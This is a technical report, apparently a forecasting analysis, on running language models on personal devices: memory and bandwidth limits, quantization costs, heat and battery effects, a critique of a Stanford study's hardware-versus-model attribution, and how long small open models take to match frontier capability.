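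| AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395, for PCs | up to 128 | 256 | 126 |
| Apple M5 Max, for laptops | up to 128 | up to 614 | not published |

The figures come from the makers, except those for the iPhones, whose bandwidth Apple doesn't publish. The 77 GB/s for the A19 Pro is an estimate based on an assumed 64-bit connection making 9.6 billion transfers per second. The 115 GB/s for the A20 Pro is 50% higher than that estimate, because Apple (2026) states that the A20 Pro has 50% more bandwidth than the A19 Pro.

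### A 2.6-billion-parameter model on an iPhone

Liquid AI's LFM2.5-2.6B takes about 1.6 GB at 0.61 bytes per parameter. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026) reports a peak memory use of 2.3 GB in tests on an iPhone 17 Pro, including the cache and working space. That leaves most of the phone's 12 GB for the system and other apps.

Dividing 77 GB/s by 1.6 GB gives a ceiling of 48 tokens per second. The phone read a 1,024-token prompt and wrote 256 tokens in 8.0 seconds. Even if reading the prompt took no time, the phone wrote 32 tokens per second, so it reached at least two-thirds of the ceiling. Writing 256 tokens at the ceiling would take 5.3 seconds, so reading the prompt took at most 2.7 seconds.

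On the iPhone 18 Pro, the ceiling rises to about 72 tokens per second. At two-thirds of that ceiling, the same model would generate about 48.

A model can run far below its ceiling. Another model of similar size, Nanbeige4.2-3B, generated only 14 tokens per second on the iPhone 17 Pro, about a third of its ceiling. It also used 4.0 GB of memory, far more than its weights take up. Either it reads much more data than its weights for each token, or the software handles its design inefficiently.

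A model can also fail to run on a device even when it should fit in memory. Under Artificial Analysis' *Mobile Device Benchmark Set Methodology*, a model qualifies for phone testing if it fits in 8 GB with an 8,000-token cache. Of the 41 builds scored at launch, 33 ran successfully on the iPhone 17 Pro.

### A 32-billion-parameter model on an RTX 5090

Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 32.8 billion parameters and takes about 19.8 GB in Q4_K_M. Its cache adds 0.26 megabytes per token, or about 1 GB at 4,000 tokens. With 1.5 GB for the system, the total is about 22 GB, which fits in the card's 32 GB.

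Every token uses all the weights, so the ceiling is 1,792 ÷ 19.8, or about 90 tokens per second. Measurements on the DGX Spark suggest how close Nvidia hardware gets to its ceiling with models of this kind. JetsonHacks' *llama.cpp on NVIDIA DGX Spark* (2025) lists 29.4 tokens per second for a 7-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, which is 87% of its ceiling, and 79.8 for a 4-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, which is 74%. If the RTX 5090 reaches between two-thirds and 87% of its ceiling, it will generate 60 to 79 tokens per second. The lower end is the safer guess, because fixed delays between steps take up a larger share of the time on a faster card.

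Reading a 32,000-token prompt takes about 2.1 × 10¹⁵ operations. The card's dense 16-bit peak is about 210 trillion operations per second, so this takes at least 10 seconds. At its dense 4-bit peak of 1,676 trillion, the minimum would be 1.3 seconds. Storing the weights at 4 bits isn't enough to get the 4-bit speed, since most software expands them to 16 bits before multiplying.

Nvidia also sells a laptop chip called the RTX 5090, which has 24 GB of memory and half the bandwidth of the desktop version. Qwen3 32B still fits, but it leaves only a few gigabytes for context and generates at most 45 tokens per second.

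### gpt-oss-120b in 128 GB of shared memory

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is a mixture-of-experts model with 117 billion parameters, of which it uses 5.1 billion for each token. Its file takes 63 GB, about half the memory of a DGX Spark. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) confirms that the model also fits on an Apple M4 Max with 128 GB.

At the file's average of 0.54 bytes per parameter, 5.1 billion parameters take 2.8 GB, so the Spark's ceiling is 273 ÷ 2.8, or about 98 tokens per second. JetsonHacks measured 52.9. Part of the gap arises because the average understates how much data the Spark reads per token. OpenAI stores only the experts at 4 bits, and the layers that every token uses take more bits per parameter. If those layers hold 1.5 billion parameters at one byte each, the Spark reads about 3.4 GB per token and the ceiling falls to about 80 tokens per second.

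Software accounts for some of the rest. Ollama's *NVIDIA DGX Spark performance* reports 41.1 tokens per second for the same model on the same machine. Results for the smaller gpt-oss-20b vary even more. LMSYS (2025) measured 49.7 tokens per second, Ollama 58.3 and JetsonHacks 79.7. A single measured speed can therefore be well below what the hardware allows.

The Spark read a 2,048-token prompt in 1.2 seconds, or about 1,690 tokens per second. A 32,000-token prompt would take about 22 seconds rather than 19, because reading slows as the context grows. The model also has to load first, which the user comparison *DGX Spark vs. Strix Halo* reports took 100 seconds on the Spark and 22 seconds on a PC with AMD's Ryzen AI Max chip.

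A fast graphics card runs a model much more slowly when the model doesn't fit in its memory. *NVIDIA DGX Spark vs Mac Studio vs RTX-4080* (2025) ran gpt-oss-120b on an RTX 4080, which has 16 GB of memory, and most of the model overflowed into the PC's ordinary memory. The RTX 4080 generated 12.5 tokens per second, compared with 41 for the Spark, even though the card's own memory is 2.6 times as fast as the Spark's.

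### Why mixture-of-experts models suit shared memory

A model that used all 117 billion parameters for every token would have to read 63 GB each time, which would limit the Spark to about 4 tokens per second. A mixture of experts needs memory for all its parameters but bandwidth only for the active ones. JetsonHacks' results show both effects:

| Model on a DGX Spark | Parameters (billions) | Active (billions) | File (GB) | Tokens per second | After 32,000 tokens of context |
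|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, 8-bit | 7.6 | 7.6 | 8.1 | 29.4 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B, 8-bit | 30.5 | about 3 | 32.5 | 60.0 | 27.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b, 4-bit | 117 | 5.1 | 63.4 | 52.9 | 38.8 |
| GLM 4.5 Air, 4-bit | 110 | 12 | 72.9 | 22.6 | 13.2 |

Qwen3 Coder uses four times as much memory as Qwen2.5 Coder but generates text twice as fast. The last two models are almost the same size, but gpt-oss-120b is 2.3 times as fast as the other, which is close to the ratio of their active parameters.

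This design also trades memory for speed on phones. Liquid AI's LFM2.5-8B-A1B activates 1.5 billion of its 8.5 billion parameters. Liquid AI's *Introducing Pipette* reports that on a Samsung Galaxy S26 Ultra, the model generates text 2.4 times as fast as a 4-billion-parameter model that uses all its weights, but its memory use peaks at 5.7 GB. Phones have little spare memory, so they benefit less from this design than a desktop with 128 GB does.

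### What recent devices changed

| Change | Examples | Check it relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| Memory shared by processor and graphics unit | Apple's M-series, Ryzen AI Max, DGX Spark | Memory |
| More bandwidth | A20 Pro, 50% above A19 Pro | Writing speed |
| Matrix units | Graphics cores of the A19 Pro and later, Nvidia's tensor cores, neural units in Snapdragon and Ryzen AI chips | Time to read a prompt |
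| 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic | A20 Pro, Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5, RTX 50 series | Time to read a prompt |
| Cooling | iPhone 17 Pro and 18 Pro | Sustained use |

In an ordinary PC, the graphics card has a small, fast memory, and the main processor has a larger, slower one. When the two share one pool of memory, the graphics unit can use all of it, which is why a 128 GB machine can hold gpt-oss-120b. But the shared pool is usually slower than a gaming card's memory. The Spark has four times the RTX 5090's capacity but less than a sixth of its bandwidth, so it would run Qwen3 32B at 14 tokens per second at most.

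Nvidia's gaming cards have had matrix units, called tensor cores, for years. Apple added matrix units to each graphics core of the A19 Pro in 2025, and the A20 Pro also doubles the Neural Engine from 16 cores to 32. Triggs (2026) notes in *Apple's A20 Pro chip puts the iPhone 18 Pro well ahead* that Apple's matrix units now support 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 already supported that format, as well as 4-bit and 2-bit integers.

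The A20 Pro's extra bandwidth matters more for writing. Reports disagree about how Apple achieved it. Notebookcheck points to leaks of a 96-bit memory connection, up from 64 bits, while Triggs cites reports of a newer type of memory. Charlton (2026) notes in *iPhone 18 Pro* that Apple's A-series and M-series chips share much of their architecture, so the M6, which Apple revealed on August 25, 2026, may bring similar changes to Macs.

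An early test suggests a larger gain than bandwidth alone would give. Dexter (2026) reports in *Новый чип A20 Pro — это просто зверь* that an enthusiast ran a 27-billion-parameter model on the iPhone 18 Pro at about twice the iPhone 17 Pro's speed. At 4 bits per weight, the model would need at least 13.5 GB of memory, more than the older phone has, so the test almost certainly used fewer bits. Unpacking compressed weights takes extra arithmetic, which may explain why the speed rose by more than 50%.

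Qualcomm launched the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 6 and a faster "Extreme" version on September 22, 2026. Simons (2026) reports in *The Snapdragon 8 Elite Extreme Gen 6 is a giant upgrade* that they are the first phone chips with a 5 GHz processor. A faster clock does little to help a model generate text faster when memory is the bottleneck. La Rocco's *Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 6* describes changes that are more relevant: new AI circuits and additional memory dedicated to the neural and graphics units.

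Qualcomm says the neural unit can run mixture-of-experts models of up to 30 billion parameters (Mehta, 2026, *Qualcomm's next Snapdragon flagship chip wants your AI agents to stay on-device*). That claim is about the chip, so the first thing to check is the phone's memory. A 30-billion-parameter model takes 15 GB at 4 bits per parameter, not counting quantization scales or context. A 16 GB phone can't hold both that and Android, so buyers would need a phone with more memory or a version of the model with fewer bits per parameter.

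### Why trillions of operations per second say little about writing speed

Makers advertise AI hardware in TOPS, or trillions of operations per second. Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Inference at the Edge*, ran the same 1.5-billion-parameter model at 4 bits on several devices:

| Device | Rated TOPS | Best speed (tokens per second) | Speed after heating up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra | 45 | 12.2 | 10.4 |
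| Raspberry Pi 5 with a Hailo-10H AI chip | 40 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| iPhone 16 Pro | about 35 | 40.5 | 23.7 |

The iPhone has the lowest TOPS rating but generates tokens the fastest. Each token takes about 3 billion operations, so the Hailo chip's 40 TOPS would be enough for over 13,000 tokens per second. It generated only 6.9 per second because it had to wait for data from memory.

The phones' ratings also describe their neural units, but the test software ran on their graphics units. Phone software commonly leaves the neural unit unused. In *I Tested On-Device AI on Android and iPhone*, Sha ran Google's Gemma 4 E2B on four 2025 phone chips in Google's app, and none of the Android phones used its neural unit. The Dimensity 9500, sold as a 100 TOPS chip, generated 16 tokens per second, while the A19 Pro generated 51 and the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 generated 49. Google's Tensor G5 generated 10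 because the app could use only its main processor.

Desktop ratings are misleading in the same way. The RTX 5090's rating is 3.4 times the DGX Spark's, but its memory bandwidth, which is a better guide to writing speed, is 6.6 times as high. Writing 90 tokens per second with Qwen3 32B takes about 6 trillion operations per second, or 0.2% of the RTX 5090's rating. Both Nvidia ratings also assume 4-bit arithmetic and sparsity.

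Arithmetic speed helps when the device can process many tokens together. Argmax's *iphone 17 on device inference benchmarks* reports that speech transcription reached over 15 trillion operations per second on the iPhone 16 Pro's Neural Engine, close to its 16-bit peak of 17.5 trillion. Faster arithmetic can also speed up reading a long prompt if the software uses the right circuits.

### Heat and battery

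Short tests overstate the speed a phone can sustain. Tummalapalli and colleagues had each device generate 20 long answers with a one-second pause between them. The iPhone 16 Pro fell 38% below its peak speed within a few answers and was 41.5% below it by the end. The S24 Ultra lost about 15%, but its screen was off and its settings were chosen to limit heat. The researchers tested only one phone of each model, so others may behave differently.

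Phones have to slow down when they get hot because people hold them. *EnerInfer* (2026) gives 42°C as a typical limit for the back of the phone. It also found that phones run the neural processing unit and memory at full speed by default while generating text, and that choosing their speeds more carefully produced 38% more tokens per joule. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) points out that slowing down because of heat can increase total energy use, because the phone works for longer.

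Newer iPhones should hold their speed better. Apple claims up to 40% better sustained performance for the iPhone 17 Pro over its predecessor, and a further gain of up to 40% for the iPhone 18 Pro. The iPhone 18 Pro's gain comes from a larger vapor chamber, a flat sealed part that spreads heat, and from placing the memory beside the chip instead of on top of it. If both gains applied in full to language models, the iPhone 16 Pro's 23.7 tokens per second would rise to about 46. That is an upper estimate, because "up to" gains are rarely reached in full.

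The iPhone 16 Pro used 5% of its battery to generate 20 answers totaling about 16,000 tokens. A reasoning model can generate that many tokens for one hard question, and a larger model would use more energy for each token.

Laptops have more cooling but also draw more power. On battery, the study's laptop with an RTX 4050 graphics chip held about 132 tokens per second at 34 watts, less than half the chip's 75-watt rating. It used 12% of its battery in under six minutes, a rate that would drain a full charge in about 45 minutes, though Tummalapalli and colleagues estimate two to three hours of continuous use.

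### What 4-bit and lower formats cost in accuracy

All three worked examples rely on 4-bit weights, so they are useful only if the model still works well at that precision. Models often do, including ones smaller than DeepSeek-R1. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and found that 4-bit weights caused almost no loss of accuracy if the rest of the arithmetic stayed at 16 bits. Lower precision brought a serious risk of lost accuracy, which depended on the model and the difficulty of the task.

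Long inputs are a known weak point for quantized models. In *Does Quantization Affect Models' Performance on Long-Context Tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) found that 8-bit versions lost about 0.8% of their accuracy on average, while 4-bit versions lost up to 59%. The loss varied widely between models. With one 4-bit method, Llama 3.1 70B lost 32% on a task that Qwen2.5 72B handled well. Losses also tended to be larger in languages other than English.

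These results cover older models, and methods have improved since. They still show why an average score on short questions is weak evidence that a 4-bit model will handle a long document. Liquid AI warns that the effect varies by model, format and task. The safest figure for a forecast is the score of the exact file the device will run. Artificial Analysis tests models this way, and runs every phone model at 4 bits or fewer.

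Below 4 bits, the choice is often between a large model with very few bits per parameter and a smaller one with more. A 27-billion-parameter model takes about 3.4 GB at one bit per parameter, not counting scale factors, about the same as a 5.5-billion-parameter model in Q4_K_M. Liquid AI's test suite includes 27-billion-parameter models at one and two bits, so this choice already arises in practice on phones. A report that a phone "runs a 27B model" therefore gives little indication of how capable the phone's version is. Artificial Analysis plans to compare models by memory used, which would show more directly whether the larger or smaller model is better.

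### How long contexts and agents break the fit

The memory check for Qwen3 32B assumed a context of 4,000 tokens. A coding agent needs far more, and the median request in AgentX has 88,000 input tokens.

| Context (tokens) | Cache (GB) | Total memory (GB) | Ceiling on an RTX 5090 (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1.0 | 22 | 86 |
| 32,000 | 8.4 | 30 | 64 |
| 88,000 | 23.1 | 44 | does not fit |

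Storing the cache at 8 bits would reduce the last total to about 33 GB, right at the card's limit. Osman (2026) notes more generally in *The Desktop Frontier* that a model's supported context window may be larger than the device can hold.

Speed can also drop sharply before memory runs out. In the comparison with the RTX 4080, a Mac Studio running gpt-oss-120b fell from 34 tokens per second to 6 as the context grew. Long contexts can slow mixture-of-experts models especially, because these models read so few weights that the cache soon makes up much of the data they read. On the DGX Spark, 32,000 tokens of context cut Qwen3 Coder's speed by 54% and Qwen2.5 Coder's by 25%.

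The model's design can limit this loss. Liquid AI tested two 350-million-parameter versions of IBM's Granite on the Galaxy S26 Ultra. When the prompt grew from 256 to 4,096 tokens, one version kept 78% of its writing speed and the other kept 34%.

Agents also give the device much more to read. The Spark would take over a minute to read an 88,000-token request with gpt-oss-120b. Keeping the cache between steps avoids most of that wait but takes up memory the whole time.

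Running several agents at once helps less on a local device than in a data centre. With eight simultaneous requests, the Spark's total output rose 5.7-fold for Qwen2.5 Coder but only 2.2-fold for Qwen3 Coder, because different requests to Qwen3 Coder use different experts and the machine has to read more of them. With gpt-oss-120b, eight agents would each get about 15 tokens per second.

On phones, the context limit changes which model is best. In Artificial Analysis' tests with a 16,000-token limit, Qwen3.5 9B reached the limit before finishing 29% of its answers. A 64,000-token limit would raise its score, but that much context doesn't fit in a phone's memory. Generating a 64,000-token answer would also take about 20 minutes, even at 55 tokens per second.

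Time is often the tighter limit. Nanbeige4.2-3B shared first place with a score of 63 when allowed 16,000 tokens. When Artificial Analysis limited output to what the iPhone 17 Pro could generate in one minute, Nanbeige4.2-3B's score fell to 18, because it could generate only about 850 tokens and most of its reasoning never finished. LFM2.5-8B-A1B, the mixture-of-experts model, ranked first under that limit with a score of 47. A forecast that a phone will match a given benchmark score should therefore include how long the user is willing to wait.

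## Separating better devices from better small models

A 2026 laptop gives better answers than a 2023 laptop partly because its chip is faster and partly because the models that fit on it have improved. Forecasters need to separate these causes because only better models reach the devices people already own. The largest study of this question, *Intelligence per Watt*, by Saad-Falcon and colleagues at Stanford, credits models with more of the gain in accuracy per watt. Models probably contributed most of the gain in accuracy, but the study's hardware factor doesn't measure hardware progress.

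### What the Stanford study measured

The researchers collected about a million questions: 500,000 real ChatGPT prompts, 500,000 reasoning questions and 38,500 questions from two standard tests. They ran more than 20 open-weight models on 8 accelerators, from Apple's M4 Max to Nvidia's B200, one question at a time. Their main measure is:

accuracy per watt = share of questions answered well ÷ average power draw in watts

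A model succeeded on a question with a known answer if it gave that answer. On chat prompts, it succeeded if a judge model rated its response at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model.

Between 2023 and 2025, the share of questions that the best local model answered well rose from 23.2% to 71.3%. Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold in the study, the product of a 3.1-fold gain from models and a 1.7-fold gain from hardware.

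The study also reports that local models can handle 88.7% of the questions. That figure counts a question as answered if any local model got it right, so reaching it would take a perfect method of choosing the model in advance. The best single local model, gpt-oss-120b, answered 71.4% correctly. The study finds that choosing the best local model for each question beats the cloud on three of four tests, but the cloud scores on those tests are the same as the best single cloud model's. A fair comparison would also choose the best cloud model for each question.

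Another weakness is that the study gives conflicting information about which model judged the chat answers. Its appendix lists GPT-4o, but its list of limitations names Qwen3-235B. If the judge was Qwen3-235B, it was comparing other models' answers with its own.

### What the factor of 1.7 compares

Dividing accuracy by accuracy per watt gives the power draw. In 2025, gpt-oss-120b on an M4 Max answered 71.3% of questions well, with an accuracy per watt of 0.00418, so the chip drew 0.713 ÷ 0.00418 = 171 watts. The same division gives 293 watts for 2023. Accuracy rose by a factor of 3.1 and power draw fell by a factor of 1.7, so the "hardware" factor reflects only the newer device's lower power draw and does not account for how long each device took to answer.

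| Year in the study | Model | Device | Date of device's data sheet | Implied power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | March 2019 | 293 W |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | February 2023 | 271 W |
| 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | Apple M4 Max | 2024 | 171 W |

The dates come from the study's references. Its "2023" card was at least four years old in 2023, so the comparison covers more than five years of hardware. A 1.7-fold gain is 31% a year over two years but about 10% a year over five and a half. Newer hardware was available, since the RTX 6000 Ada's data sheet dates from February 2023.

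An appendix to the study compares the last two devices using the same model, Qwen3-4B at 4 bits:

| | RTX 6000 Ada | M4 Max |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 44.5% | 44.5% |
| Power | 220 W | 240 W |
| Time per question | 2.5 s | 3.5 s |
| Energy per question | 550 J | 840 J |

In the yearly trend, power falls by a factor of 1.6 from the Ada card to the Mac. The hardware doesn't explain this drop, because when both run the same model, the Mac draws 9% more power and uses 53% more energy.

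The Mac's power readings are also hard to reconcile. They imply 171 watts in the yearly trend, 240 watts here and about 352 watts in a comparison with the B200. Apple's *Mac Studio power consumption and thermal output (BTU) information* gives a maximum of 145 watts for an entire M4 Max desktop, measured at the wall. That machine has a smaller version of the chip than the study's 128 GB model, but 352 watts for the graphics unit alone still seems far too high. The hardware factor would be 2.0 if the true figure for 2025 were 145 watts and 0.8 if it were 352 watts.

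### Why energy is a better measure than power

A device can score well on accuracy per watt by working slowly. In one of the study's smaller tests, the model MiniMax-M2.5 attempted 80 tasks in a computer terminal on two systems:

| | Eight H100s | M4 Max |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 39.7% | 37.5% |
| Power | 1,151 W | 295 W |
| Time per task | 2.0 s | 22.3 s |
| Energy per task | 2.3 kJ | 6.6 kJ |

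The Mac looks 3.7 times better per watt, but the H100s are 3.0 times better per joule. Battery drain and electricity bills depend on energy per answer, so accuracy per joule is usually the more useful measure.

Measured per joule, the study's reported gain is 18-fold over the 16 months from April 2024 to August 2025, with a factor of 3.1 from models and 5.9 from hardware. The results come from data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H200. This measure accounts for speed but still doesn't hold the model fixed, and the study describes no run of one model on both the old and the new hardware. The factor of 3.1 again matches the gain in accuracy, so the hardware factor includes all the energy savings.

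Some of those savings probably came from the models. Mixtral 8x7B uses about 12.9 billion parameters for each token, while gpt-oss-120b uses 5.1 billion. At the same precision, any device would read 2.5 times less data per token with gpt-oss-120b. If energy fell in proportion, a 5.9-fold saving would include only a 2.3-fold saving from hardware. Longer answers from reasoning models could have the opposite effect.

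Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledge in their summary that they tested each model and accelerator as one unit and left separating their effects to future research. The combined gains of 5.3 and 18 therefore apply to whole systems, and neither split is a sound basis for projecting hardware gains.

### Local chips and data-centre chips on the same models

The study does hold the model fixed when it compares the M4 Max with data-centre chips. On four sizes of Qwen3, Nvidia's B200 was about 1.4 times as good per watt as the M4 Max. Per joule, the B200 was 1.6 to 2.3 times as good across Qwen3 and gpt-oss models, and a SambaNova accelerator was 6.5 to 7.4 times as good.

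The B200's lead depends on the doubtful 352-watt figure for the Mac. At 145 watts, the Mac would be 1.7 times better than the B200 per watt and about equal per joule on Qwen3-8B. The reported ratios also imply, oddly, that the B200 answered only about 1.6 times as fast as the Mac, although it has 15 times the memory bandwidth. The B200 was probably running far below its potential, which is common when a large chip serves one user.

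Batching gives much stronger evidence for the data centre's advantage. When the B200 handled 64 questions at once, its energy per question on Qwen3-8B fell from 6,449 joules to 548. The Mac used about 15,100 joules per question by the study's measurements, 28 times the B200's batched figure. Even if the Mac drew only 145 watts, it would use about 11 times as much as the batched B200. A personal device rarely has 64 questions to answer at once, so better chips alone won't close this gap.

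*From Minions to OpenJarvis* (2026), by Hazy Research, the Stanford lab behind the study, describes local compute as "underutilized (and getting better!)". The study makes its comparison at only one date, so it can't show that local chips are catching up.

These findings apply mainly to single questions. The tests with agents covered only 245 tasks, and the main dataset left out chat prompts in other languages or longer than 32,000 characters. Local models handled more than 93% of questions in creative fields but about 60% in architecture and engineering. The reported error in the power readings is 10% to 15%, but the study's own figures for the Mac differ from each other by much more.

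### How much ability fits in each parameter

Another way to isolate model progress is to ask how many parameters a given score requires. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define capability density as:

density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score ÷ parameters the model has

A 3-billion-parameter model that matches a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. The researchers trained small reference models of 5 million to 830 million parameters, fitted a curve linking size to test scores, and used it to rate 29 open-weight models. They found that the highest density at each date follows:

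ln(density) = A × t + B

Here t is time in days and A is about 0.007, so density doubles every ln 2 ÷ 0.007 = 99 days, or 3.3 months, and grows about 12-fold a year. In the paper's example, MiniCPM-2.4B matched Mistral 7B four months later with about 35% of the parameters. According to Tsinghua University, the same team develops the MiniCPM models.

This rate should not be extended far. Later work puts the doubling time at 3.5 months, which would mean a 1,250-fold gain over three years. Matching a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 would then take only 56 million parameters in 2026. A common illustration of the law, in which a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter one from 2023, implies only a tenfold gain, or about 2.2-fold a year. Xiao and colleagues note that the rate depends on the tests and on the reference model.

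Density also reflects training compute, so it isn't a pure measure of better software. The reference model always trains on 1 trillion tokens, so a small model trained on 15 trillion has a higher density partly because of the extra training. By the 6PD rule, training a model of a given size on 15 times as many tokens takes 15 times the compute. *A Generalized Spectral Framework to Expain Neural Scaling and Compression Dynamics* (2025) goes further and derives growing density from growing training compute. If that is even partly right, better data-centre chips improve the models on a phone whose chip hasn't changed. Testing models on the same device measures the effect of everything that went into them, including the hardware that trained them.

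The main objection to the densing law concerns factual knowledge. A model can work out an arithmetic problem, but it can't deduce the year an obscure museum opened. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates that storing such a year takes about 9 bits, and cites measurements that models hold roughly 2 to 4 bits of facts per parameter. Li, a researcher at Pine AI, wrote 1,400 factual questions in seven levels of obscurity and tested 100 open-weight models with known release dates. At a fixed model size, scores rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They would have risen by 1.29 points a month if factual knowledge followed the densing law.

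Li accepts that reasoning and instruction following fit into fewer parameters over time. The questions were designed to test what can't be compressed, so the result limits the law's scope without refuting it. Reasoning on a phone can therefore improve quickly with no change in its memory, but knowledge of obscure facts improves mainly when the phone can hold a larger model or look facts up. At Li's predicted rate, doubling a model's size would add about 4.5 points on these questions. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted knowledge better than active ones, so a desktop with 128 GB of memory has an advantage in knowledge that its text generation speed doesn't show.

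Fewer parameters don't always mean less work either. *Kinetics* (2025) found that estimates based only on arithmetic greatly overrate a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. In its tests of Qwen3 models, the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter versions were consistently less effective for the resources they used, and the 14-billion-parameter version was almost always the best choice. A forecast for a battery-powered device therefore needs to account for both the model's size and the energy it uses to produce a complete answer.

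### Crossing old and new models with old and new devices

A cleaner test would run an old and a new model on both an old and a new device. The numbers in this example are invented and show correct answers per kilojoule:

| | Old device | New device |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 | 1.5 |
| New model | 4 | 10 |

Comparing only the old pair with the new pair gives a tenfold gain and no way to divide it. The other two cells show that the new device helps by a factor of 1.5 with the old model and 2.5 with the new one. The new model might, for example, use 4-bit circuits that only the new device has. The geometric mean of the two factors gives the device's contribution:

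device factor = √(1.5 × 2.5) = 1.9

The same calculation for the model gives √(4 × 6.7) = 5.2, and the two factors multiply to 10. If the two device factors differ widely, a forecaster should report both, because their mean does not show how much the gain depends on the model.

One cell may be empty because the new model doesn't fit on the old device. In the Stanford study, for example, gpt-oss-120b needs 63 GB, but the Quadro RTX 6000 has 24 GB. The smaller gpt-oss-20b would take about 11 GB, and it averaged 66.7% in the study, compared with 72.0% for the larger version. Accuracy could therefore have risen about 2.9-fold without the Mac's extra memory, compared with 3.1-fold with it. This is the study's best evidence that the accuracy gain came mainly from better models, though it assumes that the older card could run gpt-oss-20b at a useful speed.

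*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) provides a partial test, because the MacBook Pro's maximum memory stayed at 128 GB from May 2024 to May 2026. Over that period, the score of the best model the laptop could run rose from 10 to 47 on Artificial Analysis's capability index, and the much smaller Qwen3.6 27B reached 46. The article calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, but an index score can't meaningfully double.

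The article tested each period's best model only on that period's laptop, and bandwidth rose from 400 to 614 GB/s. Dividing bandwidth by the size of the weights fills in the other cells. Each entry shows the index score and the ceiling on writing speed in tokens per second:

| | M3 Max (2023) | M5 Max (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (2024), 40 GB | 10, at most 10 | 10, at most 15 |
| Qwen3.6 27B (2026), 15 GB | 46, at most 27 | 46, at most 41 |

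The 2026 model should run well on the 2023 laptop, so the whole rise in index score from 10 to 46 came from the model. The newer laptop runs either model 1.5 times as fast. The extra speed matters because Qwen3.6 reasons before it answers. If it generates ten times as many tokens as Llama 3, each answer takes almost four times as long on the same laptop. The index scores come from full-precision versions running in data centres, and by the article's estimate, a 4-bit copy loses 1 to 3 points.

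To measure these cells properly, a tester should use the same model file, software and answer limit on both devices. Number formats need particular care because, in the Stanford study, moving from 16 bits to 4 cut energy 3- to 3.5-fold, more than the study's whole per-watt hardware factor, and lowered accuracy by about 5 points. The tester should measure power with a wall meter, because software readings for Macs and Nvidia cards may not cover the same parts. Saad-Falcon and colleagues have released their measuring software, so others could run the crossed test.

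Until someone does, a forecaster can measure model progress on one fixed device and estimate the device's contribution from its specifications. For the largest MacBook Pro, memory bandwidth grew about 20% a year from the M3 Max to the M5 Max, but capacity did not grow.

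## Estimating when a frontier capability will reach personal devices

Forecasters can estimate when a phone or gaming card will run a model as capable as today's best by measuring how long small open-weight models have taken to catch up with earlier frontier models. For a top gaming card, the delay was about 6 to 12 months in 2025, and estimates based on models released in 2026 are similar. The delay is longer for phones and ordinary laptops, and the estimates are rougher.

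### Measuring the delay

The method needs one benchmark and two records of scores on it: the best score by any model at each date, and the best score by an open-weight model that fits the chosen device. If a small model reaches a score of S on date D, then:

delay = D − T

T is the date a frontier model first scored at least S. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this formula to open models of any size.

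Frontier scores rise in jumps, so a single estimate of the delay can be misleading. In March 2025, a small model called EXAONE-Deep-32B scored 66% on the science test GPQA-Diamond. The first frontier model to beat that score was OpenAI's o1, which was released 3.4 months earlier and scored 75%. The best model before o1 scored 62% and was released 6.2 months before EXAONE-Deep-32B. The delay was therefore between 3.4 and 6.2 months.

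One remedy is to measure the lag at many thresholds. *How far behind are open models?* sets thresholds five percentage points apart and records when the first closed model and the first open model crossed each one. Another remedy is to fit one trend line to the closed models' record and another to the open models', then measure the average time between the lines.

### Epoch AI's study of gaming cards

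Epoch AI took the second approach in August 2025. It first worked out the largest model that each generation of Nvidia's top gaming card could hold, assuming 4-bit weights at 0.54 bytes per parameter, a cache for 8,000 tokens and about 2 GB for the system. The limit was 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090, which has 24 GB of memory, and 40 billion for the RTX 5090, which has 32 GB. It then compared the best open models under those limits with the frontier on four measures:

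| Measure | Average delay (months) |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 7.4 |
| LM Arena (users vote between two models' answers) | 12.4 |

The first three results are not independent, because the index included the other two tests. The delay on LM Arena, the longest of the four, was shrinking, since small models were gaining 125 rating points a year while frontier models gained 80.

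For example, OpenAI's o1, released on December 5, 2024, scored 75% on GPQA-Diamond. EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the South Korean company LG, scored 74% and came out on July 15, 2025, 7.3 months later, which is almost the same as the average delay. No model under the size limit had reached 75% when the study appeared. A one-point difference on this test is too small to matter, but requiring an exact match gives longer delays.

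### How much of the catching up was hardware

Card memory grew by a third between the two generations, which raised the size limit by a factor of 1.4. The effect on scores can be estimated from two models in the same family, Qwen3 14B and Qwen3 32B, which Alibaba released in April 2025. The 14B model scored 60% and the 32B model scored 67%. More than doubling the parameters added about 7 points, so 1.4 times as many would add about 3.

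Better models of nearly constant size added far more:

| Size | Earlier model | Score | Later model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Llama 3 8B, April 2024 | 30% | DeepSeek R1 0528 (Qwen3 8B), May 2025 | 61% |
| 14–15 billion | Phi 3 Medium, April 2024 | 33% | Phi 4 Reasoning Plus, April 2025 | 69% |
| 27–31 billion | Gemma 2 27B, June 2024 | 36% | Qwen3 30B-A3B, July 2025 | 71% |

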